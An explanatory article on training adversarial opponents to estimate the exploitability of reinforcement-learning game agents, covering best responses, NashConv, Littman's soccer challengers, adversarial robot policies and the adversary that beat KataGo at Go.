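# Training an adversary to find worst-case opponents in two-player reinforcement learning

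## What is a worst-case opponent?

In a game between two players with opposed interests, a player's worst-case opponent is the one that leaves that player with the lowest expected result. The idea comes from game theory and matters in practice because of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Reinforcement learning has produced programs that surpass human players at Go, chess and poker, but such programs have usually practised against a narrow range of opponents, often copies of themselves. A program may beat all of these opponents and still lose badly to one trained solely to beat it. Researchers now train such opponents to find out how badly a program can lose and to try to make it lose less.

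The program under test is called the agent (or, in some papers, the victim or protagonist), and the opponent trained to beat it is called the adversary.

### The game and its players

An agent acts through a *policy*, a rule that gives each available action a probability in each situation. In most current systems, a neural network computes these probabilities, and training changes the network's parameters. A *frozen* agent is one whose parameters stay fixed. At every step, the agent observes the state of the game, acts and collects a reward. The *return* is the sum of these rewards over an episode. Many papers multiply a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines a learner's goal as maximizing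 the expected discounted return. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which introduced a software library of games for this kind of research, omits the discount because most games end by themselves.

Policy-gradient methods are a common way to train. The program plays many episodes, uses them to estimate how a small change in each parameter would affect the expected return, and adjusts the parameters to increase it.

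With two learners, each player's return also depends on the other's policy, so "the best policy" is defined only relative to an opponent. The standard model is the Markov game, or stochastic game, which Shapley (1953) introduced in *Stochastic Games*. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, a retrospective on that paper, describe the model as the first general dynamic model of a game. In state $s$, the first player picks action $a$ and the second picks action $b$. The first player receives a reward $r(s,a,b)$, and the next state is $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a,b)$. The game is *zero-sum* if the second player's reward is always $-r(s,a,b)$. Turn-based games also fit this model if the player who is not on the move is given a single dummy action, "pass".

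Put the agent in the first seat with policy $\pi$ and an opponent in the second with policy $\mu$. The agent's expected return is

$$V(\pi,\mu) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t,b_t)\Big],$$

and the opponent's is $-V(\pi,\mu)$.

In poker, players cannot see the whole state, so a policy depends on everything the player has observed and done so far. Simultaneous moves are also a form of hidden information. *OpenSpiel* illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors, where one player writes a choice on paper and lays it face down, then the other does the same without knowing the first player's choice.

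### Best response, game value, equilibrium

The *best response* to the agent's policy is the opponent policy that minimises the agent's return:

$$b(\pi) = \arg\min_{\mu} V(\pi,\mu).$$

In a zero-sum game, a best response to the agent is a worst-case opponent, because it maximizes its own return by minimizing the agent's. There may be several best responses, all equally damaging.

How much can an agent secure against an opponent like that? Suppose the agent has to announce its policy first and the opponent then picks the most damaging reply. The most the agent can be sure of is $\max_\pi \min_\mu V(\pi,\mu)$. If the opponent has to announce first, the agent can get $\min_\mu \max_\pi V(\pi,\mu)$. Announcing first never helps, so the max-min is at most the min-max. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in a finite game the two are equal, provided both players may randomise:

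$$\max_\pi \min_\mu V(\pi,\mu) = \min_\mu \max_\pi V(\pi,\mu) = v^*.$$

The common number $v^*$ is the *game value*. If the players can't randomise, the max-min and min-max can differ. In rock-paper-scissors, with a win worth 1 and a loss worth −1, a player who must announce one fixed move loses every time, so the max-min is −1 and the min-max is +1. If the players can randomise, both are 0.

Some games with infinitely many strategies have no value. Shapley's conditions for Markov games, given in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Stochastic game*, are that there are finitely many states and actions and that every step has some chance of ending the game, whatever the players choose. Under those conditions the game has a value, and both players have optimal policies that depend only on the current state. A discount factor can replace the chance of ending, since $\gamma = 0.99$ has the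 same effect on expected returns as a 1% chance of stopping after each step. For games with hidden information, *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) also assumes that players never forget what they have observed.

Shapley found a procedure for computing the value, too. In modern notation, the value of each state satisfies

$$v(s) = \operatorname{val}_{a,b}\Big[r(s,a,b) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a,b)\, v(s')\Big],$$

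where val stands for the value of the one-shot game whose payoffs are in the brackets. Start from any guess for $v$, work out the right-hand side for every state, use the answers as the new guess and repeat. Each round shrinks the error by at least the factor $\gamma$. The catch is the table with an entry for every state.

The equality in this theorem is about all possible policies, but a given learning method may be unable to train a network to play the one that attains $v^*$. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that some learning algorithms cannot express a randomised policy. In rock-paper-scissors, these algorithms get the worst possible result against a best response.

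A pair of policies $(\pi^*,\mu^*)$ is a *Nash equilibrium* if neither player can gain by changing policy alone:

$$V(\pi,\mu^*) \le V(\pi^*,\mu^*) \le V(\pi^*,\mu) \quad \text{for all } \pi, \mu.$$

In a two-player zero-sum game equilibrium policies are exactly the ones that secure the game value, which is why researchers treat them as optimal. An agent that falls short of this has a positive *exploitability*:

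$$\operatorname{expl}(\pi) = v^* - \min_{\mu} V(\pi,\mu).$$

Subtracting the agent's score against the adversary from $v^*$ corrects for games that favor one player. Rudolph and colleagues calculated that 3x3 Dark Hex, a small board game in which neither player sees the other's pieces, has a value of 1 for the player who moves first, meaning a certain win. An agent that moves second can therefore lose every game to a good opponent and still have an exploitability of zero, though its raw score alone would make it look hopeless.

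### An example in rock-paper-scissors

Suppose an agent plays rock with probability 0.5, paper with probability 0.3 and scissors with probability 0.2. An opponent who always plays rock beats scissors and loses to paper, so it averages 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 a game. Always playing paper averages 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.3, and always playing scissors averages 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2.

Paper is therefore the worst-case opponent. No mixed strategy can do better against the agent, because the payoff of any mixture is a weighted average of those three numbers. The game value is 0, so the agent's exploitability is 0 − (−0.3) = 0.3.

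A worst-case opponent can be a poor player overall, since it only has to be good at beating one particular agent. Always playing paper is about as bad a policy as the game allows. Its exploitability is 1, because anyone who notices the pattern can win every round with scissors. It is still the worst-case opponent for this agent.

### NashConv, and a factor of two

Papers do not agree on what "exploitability" measures. The formula above scores one player's policy against the game value, as *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) does. Many papers instead score a pair of policies, one for each seat, by adding up both players' shortfalls. The usual name for the sum is *NashConv*:

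$$\operatorname{NashConv}(\pi,\mu) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi',\mu) - \min_{\mu'} V(\pi,\mu').$$

The game value $v^*$ has cancelled out, so there is no need to compute it. Timbers and colleagues note that finding $v^*$ is in general as hard as finding an optimal policy.

Timbers and colleagues, Rudolph and colleagues, and *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) all define exploitability as half of NashConv, which is the average over the two seats. But *Off-Policy Exploitability-Evaluation in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2020) and *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) use the term for NashConv itself, the sum over both seats. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021), which set out to reproduce published results, had to convert everything to one convention because some of the original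 papers reported one figure and some the other.

The rock-paper-scissors agent shows how much results can differ between opponents. In one column below it plays against itself, and in the other it plays against the equilibrium policy, which picks each move with probability one third.

| Measure | Agent in both seats | Agent against the equilibrium policy |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own shortfall from the game value | 0.3 | 0.3 |
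| NashConv (sum over both seats) | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Half of NashConv | 0.3 | 0.15 |

So papers can report 0.15, 0.3 or 0.6 for the same policy. The per-player terms are also easy to misread. *OpenSpiel* computes NashConv by adding up each player's gain from switching to a best response. In the right-hand column, that gain belongs entirely to the equilibrium player, who could collect 0.3 by switching to paper. The agent would gain nothing by switching, even though the 0.3 comes from a weakness in its own policy. The total is the same whichever player the gain is assigned to.

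### Why a good record proves little

Win rates and ratings average over the opponents an agent happened to meet, while exploitability depends only on the opponent that does best against it. Suppose the rock-paper-scissors agent plays in a pool where 90% of opponents always play scissors and 10% always play paper. It gains 0.2 a game against the scissors players and loses 0.3 a game against the paper players, for an average of +0.15. It wins 47% of its games and loses 32%, so its rating in that pool would look good despite its losses to paper players.

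Another problem with rating systems such as Elo is that they rank players in a single order, using one number per player based on match results. Such an order makes sense if the game is *transitive*, meaning that whenever A beats B and B beats C, A beats C. Rock-paper-scissors isn't transitive, and Timbers and colleagues note that failures of transitivity are not uncommon in games with hidden information. They add that the ranking itself can depend on which agents are in the pool.

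*Self-play*, in which an agent trains against current or past copies of itself, makes the pool of opponents about as narrow as it can get. In a symmetric game, any policy averages exactly 0 against its own copy, however exploitable it is, so the score carries no information about the worst case. Rudolph and colleagues warn that naive self-play in games with hidden information can produce maximally exploitable policies.

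A match against a very strong opponent may not reveal an agent's weaknesses, because an equilibrium policy is designed to be safe and need not exploit mistakes. A player who picks rock, paper and scissors equally often averages 0 against our agent, and also against an opponent who always plays rock. To win the 0.3 available against our agent, that player would have to play paper more often, which would make it vulnerable to scissors.

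Timbers and colleagues measured the same effect in Leduc poker, a tiny version of the game. They trained an agent for 100,000 episodes with A2C, a policy-gradient method, and matched it against a policy from CFR+, an algorithm that approaches equilibrium. After 1,000 iterations, the CFR+ policy had an exploitability of about 0.00001. It won an average of 0.72 a game against the A2C agent. The A2C agent's exact NashConv was 4.78, making it slightly more exploitable than an agent that acts at random (4.74). A best response would have averaged 2.39 a game, so the CFR+ policy won about 30% of the possible reward. In Liar's Dice, a bluffing game, it won 87%, so the share that a near-equilibrium opponent misses varies a good deal between games.

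Timbers and colleagues observe that a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns, since a best response beats both every time. They suggest also looking at how much training an adversary needs before it finds the win. Rudolph and colleagues defend exploitability as a measure because, in complex games, policies with low exploitability tend to beat their opponents reliably in practice. These two points are compatible, since low exploitability is good evidence of a strong agent, while high exploitability could mean either that the agent is weak or that it has a specific flaw.

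### Why nobody can compute it for Go

Finding an exact best response to a frozen agent is conceptually simple. The calculation works backwards from the game's possible endings and, at each of the opponent's decisions, picks the action with the highest expected payoff, given the later choices already worked out. Hidden information complicates this because the opponent has to act the same way in all the positions it cannot tell apart. The calculation then weights each of those positions by how likely chance and the agent's policy are to lead there.

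The standard way to calculate a worst-case opponent becomes impractical in very large games because it visits the whole game tree, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of states. For Leduc poker it takes about 30 microseconds. Rudolph and colleagues wrote exact calculations for five larger games, the biggest with about 29 billion states, and each runs in roughly 30 to 90 seconds on ordinary hardware. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) presents a technique that can often avoid the full traversal and that runs well on many processors at once. Two-player limit Texas hold'em, with around $10^{14}$ decision points, is about the largest game for which exact calculation is possible, and Timbers and colleagues call it barely feasible.

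No-limit hold'em has around $10^{160}$ decision points and Go about $10^{170}$. At the pace of the 29-billion-state calculation, no-limit hold'em would take something like $10^{151}$ seconds, and the universe is about $4 \times 10^{17}$ seconds old. Faster computers won't make this feasible. The calculation takes even longer if the agent runs a search before every move, because each query of its policy then requires a full search.

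That leaves approximating the best response, which freezing the agent makes possible. *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* observes that a stochastic game in which one player is a dummy reduces to a decision problem for the other player. A frozen agent still acts but no longer adapts, so it too becomes part of the environment, and ordinary reinforcement learning can train an adversary against it. This adversary is called a *learned best response*. It can do no more damage than the exact best response, so its true average result is a lower bound on the agent's exploitability.

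## How is an adversary trained against a frozen agent?

To an adversary, a frozen agent is part of the environment, which turns a two-player game into a one-player learning problem.

### From two players to one

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, give the general form of this reduction for Markov games. Suppose the game is in state $s$ and the adversary picks action $b$. The frozen agent draws its own action $a$ from $\pi(\cdot \mid s)$, and the two actions together determine what happens next. The adversary's transition and reward functions are then

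$$T_\pi(s,b) = T(s,a,b), \qquad R_\pi(s,b,s') = R(s,a,b,s'), \qquad a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s),$$

where $T$ gives the distribution of the next state in the original game and $R$ is the adversary's reward. In a zero-sum game that reward is $-r(s,a,b)$, and averaging over the agent's possible actions gives

$$P_\pi(s' \mid s,b) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,a,b), \qquad \bar R_\pi(s,b) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,r(s,a,b).$$

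Both quantities now depend only on the state and the adversary's own action. That makes the problem a *Markov decision process*, the standard one-player model in reinforcement learning. The most the adversary can get from state $s$ onwards satisfies

$$w(s) = \max_b \Big[\bar R_\pi(s,b) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_\pi(s' \mid s,b)\, w(s')\Big].$$

Shapley's equation for two players required solving a one-shot game in every state. When the agent is frozen, the adversary only has to find the action with the highest expected return in each state. Against the rock-paper-scissors agent from the previous section, the expected returns are −0.1 for rock, 0.3 for paper and −0.2 for scissors, so the adversary plays paper.

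The maximum also explains why a best response does not need to randomise. No mixture of actions can beat the best single action, as in the case of always playing paper. *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Littman, 1994) states that every Markov decision process has an optimal policy that always takes the same action in the same state. Equilibrium policies randomise so that opponents cannot predict them, but a frozen agent does not learn to exploit a predictable adversary. The adversary still acts at random during training because it has to try different actions to find out which work.

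This breaks down if the agent keeps learning, because $P_\pi$ then changes while the adversary trains. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2022) gives the example of an adversary that trains against a player who always picks rock. It learns to play paper and wins every game, then loses every game once the player switches to scissors. Bui, Mai and Nguyen also prove that when the agent's policy changes slightly, the adversary's best attainable return changes by at most an amount proportional to the square root of the policy change, measured by KL divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ). The bound is loose, though, and with $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between −1 and 1, it rules nothing out unless the KL divergence is below about 0.0003.

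### Agents with memory, games with hidden cards

The formulas above assume that the agent's action depends only on the current state. Many agents have recurrent networks, which carry a memory vector $m$ from one step to the next. Such an agent draws its action from $\pi(a \mid s,m)$, so it may act differently when it returns to the same state with a different $m$. The reduction still works if the pair $(s,m)$ replaces the state, but the adversary usually cannot see $m$. If the agent computes $m$ from things the adversary has also observed, an adversary that remembers the whole game can in principle work out $m$, while one that looks only at the current state may miss the best response. In three of the four robot games that Gleave and colleagues studied, the agents had recurrent networks, although the paper's formulas use only the current state.

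Hidden information causes a similar difficulty. A poker adversary can't see the agent's cards, but the agent's bets are evidence about them. Because the agent's policy is fixed, Bayes' rule says exactly how strong that evidence is. Let $I$ be everything the adversary has observed and $h$ a full history of the game, hidden cards included, that is consistent with $I$. Then

$$\Pr(h \mid I) \;\propto\; \Pr_{\text{chance}}(h) \prod_t \pi(a_t \mid o_t(h)),$$

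where the product runs over the agent's past decisions and $o_t(h)$ is what the agent had observed at each one. The adversary's own action probabilities cancel, because they are the same in all the histories it cannot tell apart. Suppose the agent is equally likely to hold a strong or a weak hand, and bets with 90% of its strong hands and 30% of its weak ones. After a bet, the hand is strong with probability 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75.

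These probabilities can serve as the state of a one-player problem, so an adversary that never forgets still has a deterministic best response, though one that does forget may do better by randomising. Littman points to work from the same period that used random actions to cope with incomplete perception.

### Littman's soccer challengers

The same 1994 paper contains an early experiment with adversaries trained against frozen agents. The game is simplified soccer on a grid of four rows and five columns. On each turn, both players choose to move one square or stand still, and the game carries out the two moves in random order. A player scores by carrying the ball into the goal and loses the ball by walking into the other player.

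Littman trained four policies for a million steps each. Two used Q-learning, which keeps a table estimating the future return for every state and action and treats the opponent as part of the environment. The other two used minimax-Q, a method introduced in the paper, which also includes the opponent's action in the table and picks the policy with the best worst-case return in each state. For each method, one policy trained against a random player and the other against a second learner using the same method.

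Littman then froze each policy and used Q-learning to train a "challenger" against it. Q-learning is suitable because a frozen opponent is part of the environment. The game's small size also helps. With 760 arrangements of the players and the ball and five actions in each, the table has 3,800 entries, so a million steps update each entry about 260 times on average.

| How the policy trained | Games won against a random player | Against a hand-built player | Against its own challenger |
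|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, against a random player | 99.3% | 48.1% | 35.0% |
| Minimax-Q, against another minimax-Q learner | 99.3% | 53.7% | 37.5% |
| Q-learning, against a random player | 99.4% | 26.1% | 0.0% |
| Q-learning, against another Q-learner | 99.5% | 76.3% | 0.0% |

The policy with the best record against the random and hand-built players won no games against its challenger. Q-learning produces deterministic policies, and in this game a defender who knows what a deterministic attacker will do can always block it. The game is fair, so an optimal policy would at least break even against any challenger. Littman describes the better minimax-Q policy as "beatable but only barely so", but it lost 62.5% of its completed games, so that description is too favorable.

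### The training loop

A table doesn't work for a simulated robot with dozens of joint angles and velocities, so later work used a neural network instead. Gleave and colleagues attacked agents that other researchers had trained by self-play in four games between simulated robots, including a penalty shootout and sumo wrestling. They used *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. They trained the adversary as follows.

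1. Load the agent, freeze its parameters, and give the adversary a new network with random parameters.
2. Run eight copies of the game in parallel. At every timestep, both networks receive their observations and draw actions, and the simulator moves the robots. The adversary's reward comes only at the end of a game, and is positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie.
3. After 16,384 timesteps, estimate the *advantage* $A_t$ of each action, meaning how much better things went than the adversary's value network had predicted. The value network estimates the future return from each state and trains alongside the policy.
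4. Update the adversary's policy to increase the average of $\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t, 0.8, 1.2)\, A_t\big)$, where $\rho_t$ is the new probability of the action divided by the old one. This makes good actions more likely and bad ones less likely, but removes any incentive to push a probability more than 20% in the favoured direction. Go through the batch four times, in four pieces each time, for a total of 16 updates.
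5. Discard the batch and play again with the updated adversary. Stop after 20 million timesteps, or about 1,220 batches.

The agent's network takes part only in playing the games, and no update changes it.

A reward given only for winning is called *sparse*. It measures exactly what the tester wants to know. Rewarding the adversary for, say, standing close to the goal might speed up learning, but would also steer it towards normal play. But with a sparse reward, the adversary has to win occasionally by accident before it has anything to learn from, and in three of the four games, an opponent that moved at random won less than 1% of the time.

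One of these games was You Shall Not Pass, in which a blocker tries to stop a runner from reaching a line. A blocker that moved at random almost never stopped the runner, but the trained adversary won most games.

Gleave and colleagues repeated the procedure with five random seeds for each agent and kept the most successful adversary. Every adversary's true average result is a lower bound on the agent's exploitability, so the highest is the tightest bound. The spread between seeds also shows how easily a single training run could miss a weakness, such as one that only one run in five finds. The chosen adversary should then play fresh games to re-estimate its score, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

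A single run takes about eight hours on four processor cores. Its 20 million timesteps are less than 3% of the 680 to 1,360 million used to train each agent. Counting all five seeds raises the share to between 7% and 15%. This still excludes the timesteps used to choose the settings, through manual tuning and a random search over 100 combinations on two of the games.

### What the tester can see

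With *black-box* access, a tester can play against the agent and observe its actions but can't look inside its network. Gleave and colleagues assume this access, with no limit on the number of games. They point out that the adversary has to learn by trial and error even if the tester knows the game's rules perfectly, because the next state also depends on the agent's unknown policy.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) assumes *gray-box* access, which means the tester can run the agent's network on any input and read the output, but can't read the parameters. Anyone who can run a copy of the program has this access. Unlike with black-box access, the tester can find out what the agent would do in positions that have never come up in a game.

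*White-box* access includes the agent's parameters. A tester can use them as the adversary's starting point, or use them to calculate which small changes to an observation would most affect the agent's action. Developers have white-box access to their own agents, so a black-box test may miss weaknesses they could have found using the parameters.

### Looking ahead with the agent's own network

Gray-box access and the rules of the game together allow the adversary to plan. The usual method in board games is *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each pass starts at the current position, follows a path down the tree and adds a new position at the end. A neural network estimates who will win from there, and the search uses the estimate to update its averages along the path. On the player's own turns, the path follows the move $c$ with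 the largest value of

$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\, p(c)\, \frac{\sqrt{N-1}}{1+n(c)}.$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average estimate after move $c$, $p(c)$ is the probability that the policy network gives $c$, $N$ is the number of positions examined so far from the current position, $n(c)$ is the number examined after $c$, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The second term favours moves that the search has rarely tried. The number of positions the search examines before choosing a move is its number of *visits*, and more visits usually mean stronger play.

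In self-play, the search uses the player's own network to predict the opponent's replies and treats the opponent as a good player. An adversary that searched this way would discard any trap that works on the frozen agent but would not fool a good player.

Wang and colleagues changed the search to attack KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. Their search uses the formula above on the adversary's turns and draws a move from KataGo's own policy network on KataGo's turns. The averages and counts include only finished games and positions in which the adversary is to move. After each game, training adjusts the adversary's policy network towards the moves the search favoured and its value network towards the actual result. Training uses only the adversary's turns, because training on KataGo's turns would teach the adversary to imitate KataGo.

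Drawing moves from KataGo's policy network models KataGo perfectly when it plays without search, but underestimates its strength when it searches. Wang and colleagues therefore also tried a recursive version, which runs a complete KataGo search at each of KataGo's turns in the tree. This multiplies the adversary's computation by KataGo's number of visits, so each move against KataGo with 4,096 visits would take about 4,000 times as much computation.

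The better model made a large difference for an adversary that had trained only against KataGo without search. Against KataGo with 8 visits, this adversary won 88% of its games with the recursive search and 15% with the one that uses less compute. A later adversary, which had also trained against KataGo with search, gained nothing from the recursive version up to 128 visits. It had probably learned in training which tricks work against search, though the two adversaries also used different tricks.

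More search helped the adversary only up to a point. Against KataGo with 4,096 visits, the later adversary did best when it used 128 to 600 visits.

Timbers and colleagues designed their best-response search to work in games with hidden information too. Before each pass, the search samples a complete history using exact probabilities from Bayes' rule, so the agent's hidden cards vary between passes in the right proportions. It runs the pass from that history but groups the results by what the adversary has observed. Histories that the adversary can't tell apart therefore share one set of averages and lead to the same decision.

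Starting every pass from the true state of the game, which the computer running the match knows, would be simpler but would make the adversary play as if it could see the agent's cards. The adversary could then score higher than any legal best response, so its score would no longer be a lower bound on exploitability.

To calculate the exact probabilities, the program has to keep a list of every hidden state the agent could be in, which is feasible for two private cards in hold'em but not for games with much more hidden information. The method is also much slower than calculating the worst-case opponent exactly, where that is possible. For Leduc poker, it takes 150 seconds, compared with 30 microseconds for the exact calculation. For chess and Go, Timbers and colleagues used 64 of Google's TPU chips to play games and four to train the network for one day. In both games, their search took the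 same shortcut as Wang's less compute-intensive version, drawing the agent's moves from its policy network even when the agent itself played with search.

### Starting with weaker opponents

An adversary with random parameters loses practically every game against a strong agent, so its reward hardly varies and it can't learn which moves are better. Timbers and colleagues seem to have had this problem in chess, against an agent they had trained with the method of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program. Their adversary learned to beat the version saved after 50,000 training updates but not those saved after 100,000 or more. They suspect that it never found a first win to learn from. If so, the failure is little evidence that the later versions had no weaknesses. As a possible remedy, they suggest first training the adversary's network to predict the results of the agent's games against itself.

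Wang and colleagues used a *curriculum*, a sequence of opponents from weak to strong. KataGo's whole training history is public, so the adversary could start against an early, small network that played without search. Whenever it won more than half of its games, it moved on to a later network. The eleventh network was the strongest, and from then on the curriculum doubled KataGo's search at each stage, from 2 visits up to 131,072. In these stages, the adversary had to win more than 75% of its games to advance. The curriculum had 28 stages.

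At each stage, the adversary has a realistic chance of winning some games. It can also learn from its losses, because KataGo's training method makes the network predict more than the winner, such as which player will own each point on the board. The final stages use most of the computing power, since KataGo has to search before each move. Training the adversary took less than 2% as many games as KataGo's own training, but 14% as much computing.

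An adversary's strategy can change as the curriculum moves to stronger opponents. An adversary that beat the earliest network did badly against later ones, and the finished adversary beat the strongest network but did badly against the earliest. The early stages give the adversary a starting point, and where it starts can affect which weakness it finds. For this curriculum, Wang and colleagues had given KataGo an extra rule that stopped it from passing too early. In a separate run, they started the adversary from the parameters of an early KataGo network instead of random ones. This adversary learned to set up standoffs in which whoever plays first loses stones, and KataGo had to play first because the rule did not allow it to pass. The strategy failed against KataGo without the rule.

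### Predicting the agent's moves

Changing the adversary's objective is another way to help it learn. According to Bui and colleagues, who build on the idea, Guo and colleagues proposed in 2021 that the adversary should maximize its own return minus the agent's. In a zero-sum game, this difference is twice the adversary's return, so the best response stays the same. The best response can change when the two players' rewards are not exact opposites, for instance if both lose points for a tie.

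Bui and colleagues added an *imitator*, a network that learns to predict the agent's next action from the games played so far. The adversary receives this prediction along with its usual observations. To train the imitator, they use another network that learns to distinguish the imitator's actions from the agent's, and they reward the imitator for actions that this network classifies as the agent's. They train the imitator and the adversary at the same time because the adversary's changing play keeps leading the agent into new situations. In an enhanced version, the imitator is also rewarded for lowering the adversary's return, which makes it a tougher opponent than the agent.

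If the adversary can already see everything the agent's action depends on, a prediction made from the same information can only make a good policy easier to find, not raise the best achievable result. In Sumo Humans, a wrestling match between humanoid robots, the basic version won 73% of its games, compared with 36% for Guo's method and 22% for Gleave's. When Bui and colleagues blanked out the adversary's view of its opponent, its win rate fell only to 69%, so it was relying heavily on the predictions. But in You Shall Not Pass, the basic version won 58% of its games, compared with 68% for Guo's method, and the enhanced version only roughly matched Guo's method at 67%.

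The comparison with Gleave's method needs some caution, because that method won 56% of games in You Shall Not Pass when Bui and colleagues reran it, while Gleave and colleagues had reported 86% for their best adversary. Differences in seeds or set-up can apparently matter as much as the choice of method.

Wang and colleagues proposed a similar idea for Go. They would train a copy of KataGo's network to predict the moves that KataGo makes after searching, which would give the adversary's search a better model of KataGo with almost no extra computation per move. Starting from a copy requires white-box access to KataGo. Training a predictor from random parameters would not, but they expect it to need even more data than the tens of millions of timesteps that Bui and colleagues used for robots.

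*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent way to reduce training time. Its adversaries share the agents' environment but take no direct part in their task. At every step, a recurrent network uses what the adversaries can observe to estimate a reward based on the damage the agents suffer and the delay to their task. On one map of the strategy game StarCraft II, training took 2 million episodes instead of the 18 million needed with a conventional reward. Like a curriculum, a reward at every step helps when feedback is scarce, but an adversary may then learn to cause damage or delay without making the agent lose. The experiments used StarCraft battles and simulated traffic with several parties, so the ninefold reduction may not carry over to two-player games.

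## How close does a trained adversary come to the true worst case?

A trained adversary can prove that an agent is at least a certain amount worse than optimal, but never that it is no worse than that. The proof takes two lines. For any adversary policy $\hat\mu$, good or bad,

$$\min_\mu V(\pi,\mu) \;\le\; V(\pi,\hat\mu),$$

$$\operatorname{expl}(\pi) = v^* - \min_\mu V(\pi,\mu) \;\ge\; v^* - V(\pi,\hat\mu).$$

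The first line holds because $\hat\mu$ is one of the policies over which the minimum is taken, and the second follows by subtracting both sides from the game value. Both hold however the adversary learned. Timbers and colleagues point out that if the agent is slow to query, the adversary can plan against an imitation of it. The resulting adversary is weaker, but what it wins from the real agent is still a valid bound.

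A valid bound can also be uninformative. The rock-paper-scissors agent from the first section has an exploitability of 0.3. An adversary that has learned to play rock against it averages −0.1, which proves only that the exploitability is at least −0.1, and exploitability is never negative. An adversary's result is informative only if it exceeds the game value. If nobody knows the game value, the tester can train an adversary for each seat and average their results, because the two seats' game values cancel. In a game without draws, the adversaries then need to win more than half of their games, whereas a copy of the agent would win exactly half.

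### Where the shortfall comes from

Let $\mathcal N$ be the set of policies that the adversary's network can express, and $\mu_\infty$ the policy that training would settle on if it ran forever. The gap between the adversary and a best response then splits into three parts:

$$V(\pi,\hat\mu) - \min_\mu V(\pi,\mu) = \underbrace{\min_{\mu\in\mathcal N} V(\pi,\mu) - \min_\mu V(\pi,\mu)}_{\text{limited network}} + \underbrace{V(\pi,\mu_\infty) - \min_{\mu\in\mathcal N} V(\pi,\mu)}_{\text{exploration, local optima}} + \underbrace{V(\pi,\hat\mu) - V(\pi,\mu_\infty)}_{\text{too little training}}$$

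A table with an entry for every situation can represent any policy, but a neural network uses the same parameters in all situations, so learning to play one well can worsen its play in another. The 2020 preprint by Timbers and colleagues compared the two in Leduc poker, against an agent that acts at random. The tabular version of their adversary recovered 99.6% of the exact NashConv and the neural version 85.9%. The version published in 2022 reports 98% for a neural adversary, so most of the 14 points missing in the preprint were not due to an inherent limit of neural networks.

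Exploration fails when the adversary never happens to win. Suppose the agent loses only to one particular sequence of ten moves, and the adversary has five options for each move. An adversary that moves at random plays that sequence about once in 9.8 million games, so the sequence has about a 2% chance of occurring in a training run of 200,000 games.

At a local optimum, the adversary has learned something useful, but no small change improves it further. For example, a poker adversary that still plays the later betting rounds badly loses less by folding early than by playing on, so training makes it fold more often. It then rarely reaches the later rounds and never gets the practice that would make playing on profitable.

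Too little training is the simplest reason an adversary falls short of the worst case, and often the easiest to spot. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) trained responses to opponents with fixed strategies in a network-security game, using five random seeds. A method that decomposes the problem converged near the reference lines on the learning curves, which the paper interprets as a sign that its strategies were close to best responses. Two other versions did not get that close within the measured time. If a learning curve is still rising, more training will probably help. A flat curve is harder to interpret, because an adversary stuck at a local optimum also produces one.

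### The best of several runs

A tester who keeps the best of several adversaries has to test that adversary again on fresh games, for the reasons given in the previous section. Without the retest, the error can be large.

Suppose five adversaries each have a true win rate of 50%, which is no evidence of a weakness in the agent, and each plays 100 test games. The standard error of each measured win rate is 5 points, and the highest of the five will be about 56% on average, so a sound agent would appear to have a weakness. Most errors in this kind of test have the opposite effect and make an agent look safer than it is.

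If the chosen adversary then wins 600 of 1,000 fresh games, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that its true win rate is at least about 57%.

Rudolph and colleagues dealt with the same bias when they compared ways of training agents. They tried 50 combinations of settings with three seeds each, then reran the best five with ten fresh seeds. New seeds show whether a training method works reliably. A tester who only wants a bound for one agent needs only new games, but anyone who claims that an attack method works needs new seeds too.

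Within each run, Timbers and colleagues averaged the results of the last five versions of the adversary's network rather than choosing the best one. An adversary that chose one of the five at random before each game would get this average score, so the average is also a valid bound, though usually a little lower than the bound from the best of the five.

### Checks against exact values

Researchers can measure how far an adversary falls short only if they know the true worst case, which requires a small enough game or a simple enough agent. Timbers and colleagues tested their adversary against a random player in 13 games, and in 11 of them it collected at least 95% of the available reward. The exceptions were limit hold'em and chess, both at 90%. For chess, they assume that a best response would win every game, which seems safe against random moves. Even a decent club player would win nearly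 every game, so the missing 10% mostly reflects the adversary's poor play.

Random players are easy targets, and they behave the same way whatever happens in the game. For a harder test, Timbers and colleagues used policies from CFR+, an equilibrium-finding algorithm, which they stopped after ten iterations so that the policies would still be exploitable. In seven small games, the adversary recovered between 94.9% and 99.9% of the exact NashConv. With more iterations, the exact NashConv approaches zero and percentages stop being informative, because a tiny absolute error becomes a large relative one.

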